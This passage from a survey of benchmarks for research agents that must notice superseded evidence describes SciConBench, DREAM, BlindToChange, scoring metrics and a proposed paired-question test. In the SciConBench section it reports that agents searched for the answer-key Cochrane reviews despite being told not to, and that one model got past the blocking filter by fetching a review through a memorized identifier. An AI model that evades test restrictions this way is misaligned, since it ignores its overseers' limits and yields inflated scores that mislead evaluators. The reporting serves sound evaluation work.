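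A stored copy of the web, with a date for each item, works much better than a filter. *OWE-Bench* reports that its copy returned none of 1,100 items created after the cutoff date. Three of 300 searches for research papers returned an item that was too new or had no clear date. The ranking still slightly favored papers that became prominent later, about as much as live search does. This bias is acceptable in a test on historical questions if it is disclosed.

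### SciConBench

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciConBench, the benchmark closest to a research agent's real work. It turns the stated objective of each Cochrane review into a question and uses the reviewers' conclusion as the answer. It had 9,107 questions in January 2026 and 9,214 by October. According to its website, software adds new reviews at the start of each month and replaces superseded ones with their latest editions.

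Without restrictions, an agent could look up the Cochrane review. Jung reports in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* that agents searched for the reviews even when told not to. The benchmark therefore runs each agent in a "clean room", which blocks Cochrane's websites, any page that mentions Cochrane or the review's title, and search results published after the review. In a check of 150 search results and pages, the filter caught 97 percent of the leaks, including every copy of the review itself. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around an early version of the filter by requesting a review from another database using an identifier it had memorized.

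A language model splits the agent's conclusion and the reviewers' conclusion into single facts, and another judges whether they match. Suppose an agent states ten facts, of which the review supports six and contradicts one, and covers four of the reviewers' ten facts:

precision = 0.6 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.54

recall = 4 / 10 = 0.40

F1 = 2 × 0.54 × 0.40 / (0.54 + 0.40) = 0.46

The launch evaluation tested eight systems on 268 reviews too new to be in the models' training data. OpenAI's o3-deep-research did best in the clean room, with an F1 of 0.337. Blocking lowered every system's score. Without it, o3-deep-research reached 0.508, which means that much of its apparent skill came from finding the answer. In a September 2026 round on 185 newer reviews, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411, while six other recent models scored between 0.299 and 0.324.

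A true statement lowers precision if the review doesn't mention it, so an F1 of 0.411 does not mean that 59 percent of what the agent wrote was wrong. Agents also write far more than reviewers do. In the clean room, o3-deep-research stated about 30 facts per answer, compared with about 11 in the reviewers' conclusions. More worrying, 45 to 84 percent of the answers, depending on the system and setting, contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. The judge is imperfect, but it agreed with two doctors on about 70 percent of the precision labels, as often as the doctors agreed with each other.

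SciConBench keeps its answer key current, but its score is a weak measure of whether an agent relies on outdated evidence. Few Cochrane updates change a conclusion, so an agent that copied the previous edition of every review would usually be right. The clean room can even give the agent access to an earlier edition if its title was different. Jung and colleagues could learn more by reporting a separate score for reviews whose conclusions changed.

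The date limit is also too late. One review in the benchmark, on therapy for insomnia in people with cancer, appeared on 31 October 2025 but uses a literature search from April. An agent may find a trial from July, correctly take it into account and lose points because the reviewers never saw it. Limiting the agent to evidence available by the review's search date would avoid this.

### DREAM

Reference answers are harder to write for open-ended reports, since two good reports on the same question may cover different things. Many benchmarks use a language model to grade the report against a list of criteria. If that model cannot search, it may accept a well-written report that is a year out of date.

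*DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the judge an agent too. Before it sees any report, the judge searches for current information on the question and writes a checklist of yes/no items. For a question about TikTok's legal status in the United States, one item checked whether the report gave 23 January 2026 as the current deadline for selling the company's US business. The older DeepResearch Bench checked only whether the report gave a deadline, so an expired deadline would satisfy it.

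For a controlled test, the researchers chose 20 questions on fast-changing subjects and produced three reports on each. One used information up to December 2025, and the other two imitated reports written with knowledge ending in January 2025 and January 2024.

| Knowledge in the report ends | DREAM's score for key information |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 79.35 |
| January 2025 | 44.80 |
| January 2024 | 22.34 |

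DeepResearch Bench gave the current reports a comprehensiveness score of 50.02 and gave 50.04 to those that ended in January 2025, so the score did not reflect that the latter were a year out of date.

In another test, the researchers replaced true claims with false ones and gave each false claim a source that supported it. As they replaced more claims, DeepResearch Bench's citation score stayed the same, while DREAM's factuality score fell steadily. Outdated claims can also pass a citation check, because an old paper supports them.

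These results show that an agent can recognize reports that miss recent events, but not that it can tell when old evidence is still the best available. All 20 questions were about subjects where newer information mattered, and a checklist written from current sources may reward a report for mentioning recent papers of little value. The score also treats a missing fact and an outdated one alike, although a reader is worse off with the wrong deadline than with none. If the judge's search misses a decisive trial, a report that also misses it won't lose points.

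### Changes that the question does not mention

A user who asks about a treatment rarely asks whether the evidence for it has been overturned. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tests how much this matters by asking about the same event directly and indirectly. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died in March 2026. The direct question is whether he is alive, and the indirect one is which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword for a new book.

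The researchers tested eight leading models with web search, using deaths and departures from office that happened after the models' training data ended. They kept an indirect question only if the model named the person every time it answered without search. If the model then stopped naming the person when it could search, the search was probably the reason.

With high reasoning effort, nearly every system answered at least 96.5 percent of the direct questions about deaths correctly. On indirect questions, accuracy fell by a median of 27.5 points with high effort and 40.5 points with low effort. The drop was smaller for people who had left office, at 15 points with high effort and 18.7 with low. In most failures involving deaths, the agent never searched to check whether the person was still alive.

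A test that asks agents directly whether a claim is outdated will therefore overestimate how often they notice without being asked. But this test detects only missed changes. Every person in it had died or left office, so an agent that assumed this about everyone would get a perfect score.

### What to measure

An evaluation needs several measures, because an agent can do well on one by doing badly on another.

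| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| As-of accuracy | Share of answers that are correct for the question's as-of date |
| Outdated-answer rate | Share of answers that were once correct but had been replaced by the as-of date |
| Historical accuracy | As-of accuracy on questions about a past date |
| Flag precision | Share of the claims flagged as superseded that really are |
| Flag recall | Share of the superseded claims that the agent flags |
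| Brier score | Average squared difference between the stated chance that a claim still holds and the outcome (1 if it holds, 0 if not) |

The outdated-answer rate separates old answers from other mistakes. Two agents may both have an as-of accuracy of 70 percent, but if one gives outdated answers to 25 percent of the questions and the other to 5 percent, only the first has a serious problem with dates. Calculating this rate requires an answer key that lists earlier answers and when each stopped being correct.

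Measuring accuracy on questions about past dates reveals agents that always give the latest answer. In TempoMed-Bench, a single accuracy figure would have hidden how badly models did on past guidance. Reporting results by how fast the answers change also helps. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks only distinguish current from outdated information, so they don't show whether an agent checks a weekly statistic more often than a settled finding.

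A Brier score means little without a comparison. If 96 of 100 claims still hold, an agent that gives every claim a 96 percent chance scores 0.038. That is much better than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent, but the agent has not distinguished any claim from another. A useful agent has to beat the score from giving every claim the base rate, which is the share of all claims that still hold.

### When most flags are wrong

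Suppose an agent flags 80 percent of superseded claims and 17.5 percent of sound ones. The share of its flags that are correct depends on what fraction of the claims are superseded, as with the classifiers that predict changed conclusions.

| Superseded claims in 100 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 16.8 | 16% |
| 20 | 16 | 14 | 53% |
| 50 | 40 | 8.75 | 82% |

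The formula behind the table is:

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of claims that are superseded, r is the recall, and f is the share of sound claims that the agent flags.

The first row is realistic for the conclusions of Cochrane reviews, since only about 3 or 4 percent of ordinary updates change a conclusion. The second row might suit conclusions that nobody has checked for a decade or two. The third is closer to the share of reviews that need some kind of update after five or six years. Most of an agent's flags could therefore be wrong if a flag means "the conclusion has changed" but right if it means "this review needs updating", although r and f would probably differ between the two tasks.

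When few claims are superseded, reducing false alarms improves precision much more than catching more superseded claims does. In the first row, catching every superseded claim would raise precision only from 16 to 19 percent. For half of its flags to be correct, the agent could flag at most 3.3 percent of sound claims. If a second check of each flagged claim had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, precision would rise to 47 percent, but the agent would catch only 64 percent of superseded claims. Two checks by the same model would probably share many mistakes, so the gain in precision would be smaller.

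The flags are still useful if the agent states the right probabilities. In the first row, a flagged claim has an 84 percent chance of still holding and an unflagged one a 99 percent chance. An agent that gives these figures gets a Brier score of 0.035, slightly better than the 0.038 it would get by giving every claim 96 percent. If it instead treats every flagged claim as false and every unflagged claim as true, it scores 0.176, much worse than if it had ignored the flags.

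A benchmark with too many superseded claims can hide this problem. The test of DeepEvidence, for example, included only reviews whose conclusions had changed. Developers still need to include extra superseded claims, since a random sample would need about 2,500 Cochrane conclusions to include 100 that changed. They should measure r and f separately, then use the formula to calculate precision for the share of superseded claims they expect in real use.

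### Pairs of questions

None of these benchmarks would catch both an agent that misses new evidence and one that trusts whatever is newest. A test made of paired questions could. The newer source would be right in one question and the older source in the other, while the dates and wording would be as similar as possible. Here is an invented pair about two drugs:

| Question | 2014 trial | 2025 trial | Best answer |
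|---|---|---|---|
| Does drug A prevent strokes? | 400 patients, finds a benefit | 9,000 patients, finds none | No |
| Does drug B prevent strokes? | 9,000 patients, finds a benefit | 400 patients, finds none | Yes |

An agent that always follows the newer trial answers "no" twice, and one that always follows the older trial answers "yes" twice. Each gets half of the questions right, the same accuracy expected from guessing. The test should therefore give credit only when both answers in a pair are correct. Agents that always follow the newer trial or always follow the older one then score zero, and an agent that guesses scores 25 percent on average.

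An agent could do well on pairs like this one just by choosing the larger trial, so in other pairs the newer source could be a reprint of old advice, a non-randomized study or a trial in different patients. Some pairs could use the same two guidelines with different as-of dates, so that the older guideline is right for one date and the newer for the other.

The questions should not mention that anything has changed. For each, the agent would give an answer, flag any superseded claim it found and state the chance that its conclusion still holds. The test should also include claims that newer studies have confirmed, to measure how often the agent wrongly flags them as superseded.

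Much of the material already exists, but the matched pairs and the pair score are a proposal that nobody has tried.

| Part of the test | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Newer source is right | MedChangeQA's changed Cochrane verdicts and ChronoEvo's guideline changes | A matching question in which the older source is right |
| Older source is right for a past date | TempoMed-Bench's historical questions | A search tool that shows only what was available then |
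| Older source is right today | Cochrane updates that added trials and kept the conclusion | A set of cases in which a newer, weaker study disagrees |
| Limited search | The dated copy described in *OWE-Bench* and the blocking used by Jung and colleagues | Limits based on each review's search date |
| Indirect wording | Questions about deaths and offices by Phukan and colleagues | The same method for research findings |
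| Grading | The fact-by-fact scoring of Jung and colleagues and the checklists of Ben Avraham and colleagues | Scores for pairs, flags and stated probabilities together |

The hardest test set to build is the one in which an older source is right today. Researchers could start with Cochrane updates that added a trial with contrary results but left the conclusion unchanged. Experts would then have to confirm that the reviewers kept the conclusion because the older evidence was better, rather than because they were slow to change their minds.

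Two hundred pairs would be enough for a first version, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points on the pair score. The pairs would need to be checked regularly, because a third trial could reverse the correct answer to either question.
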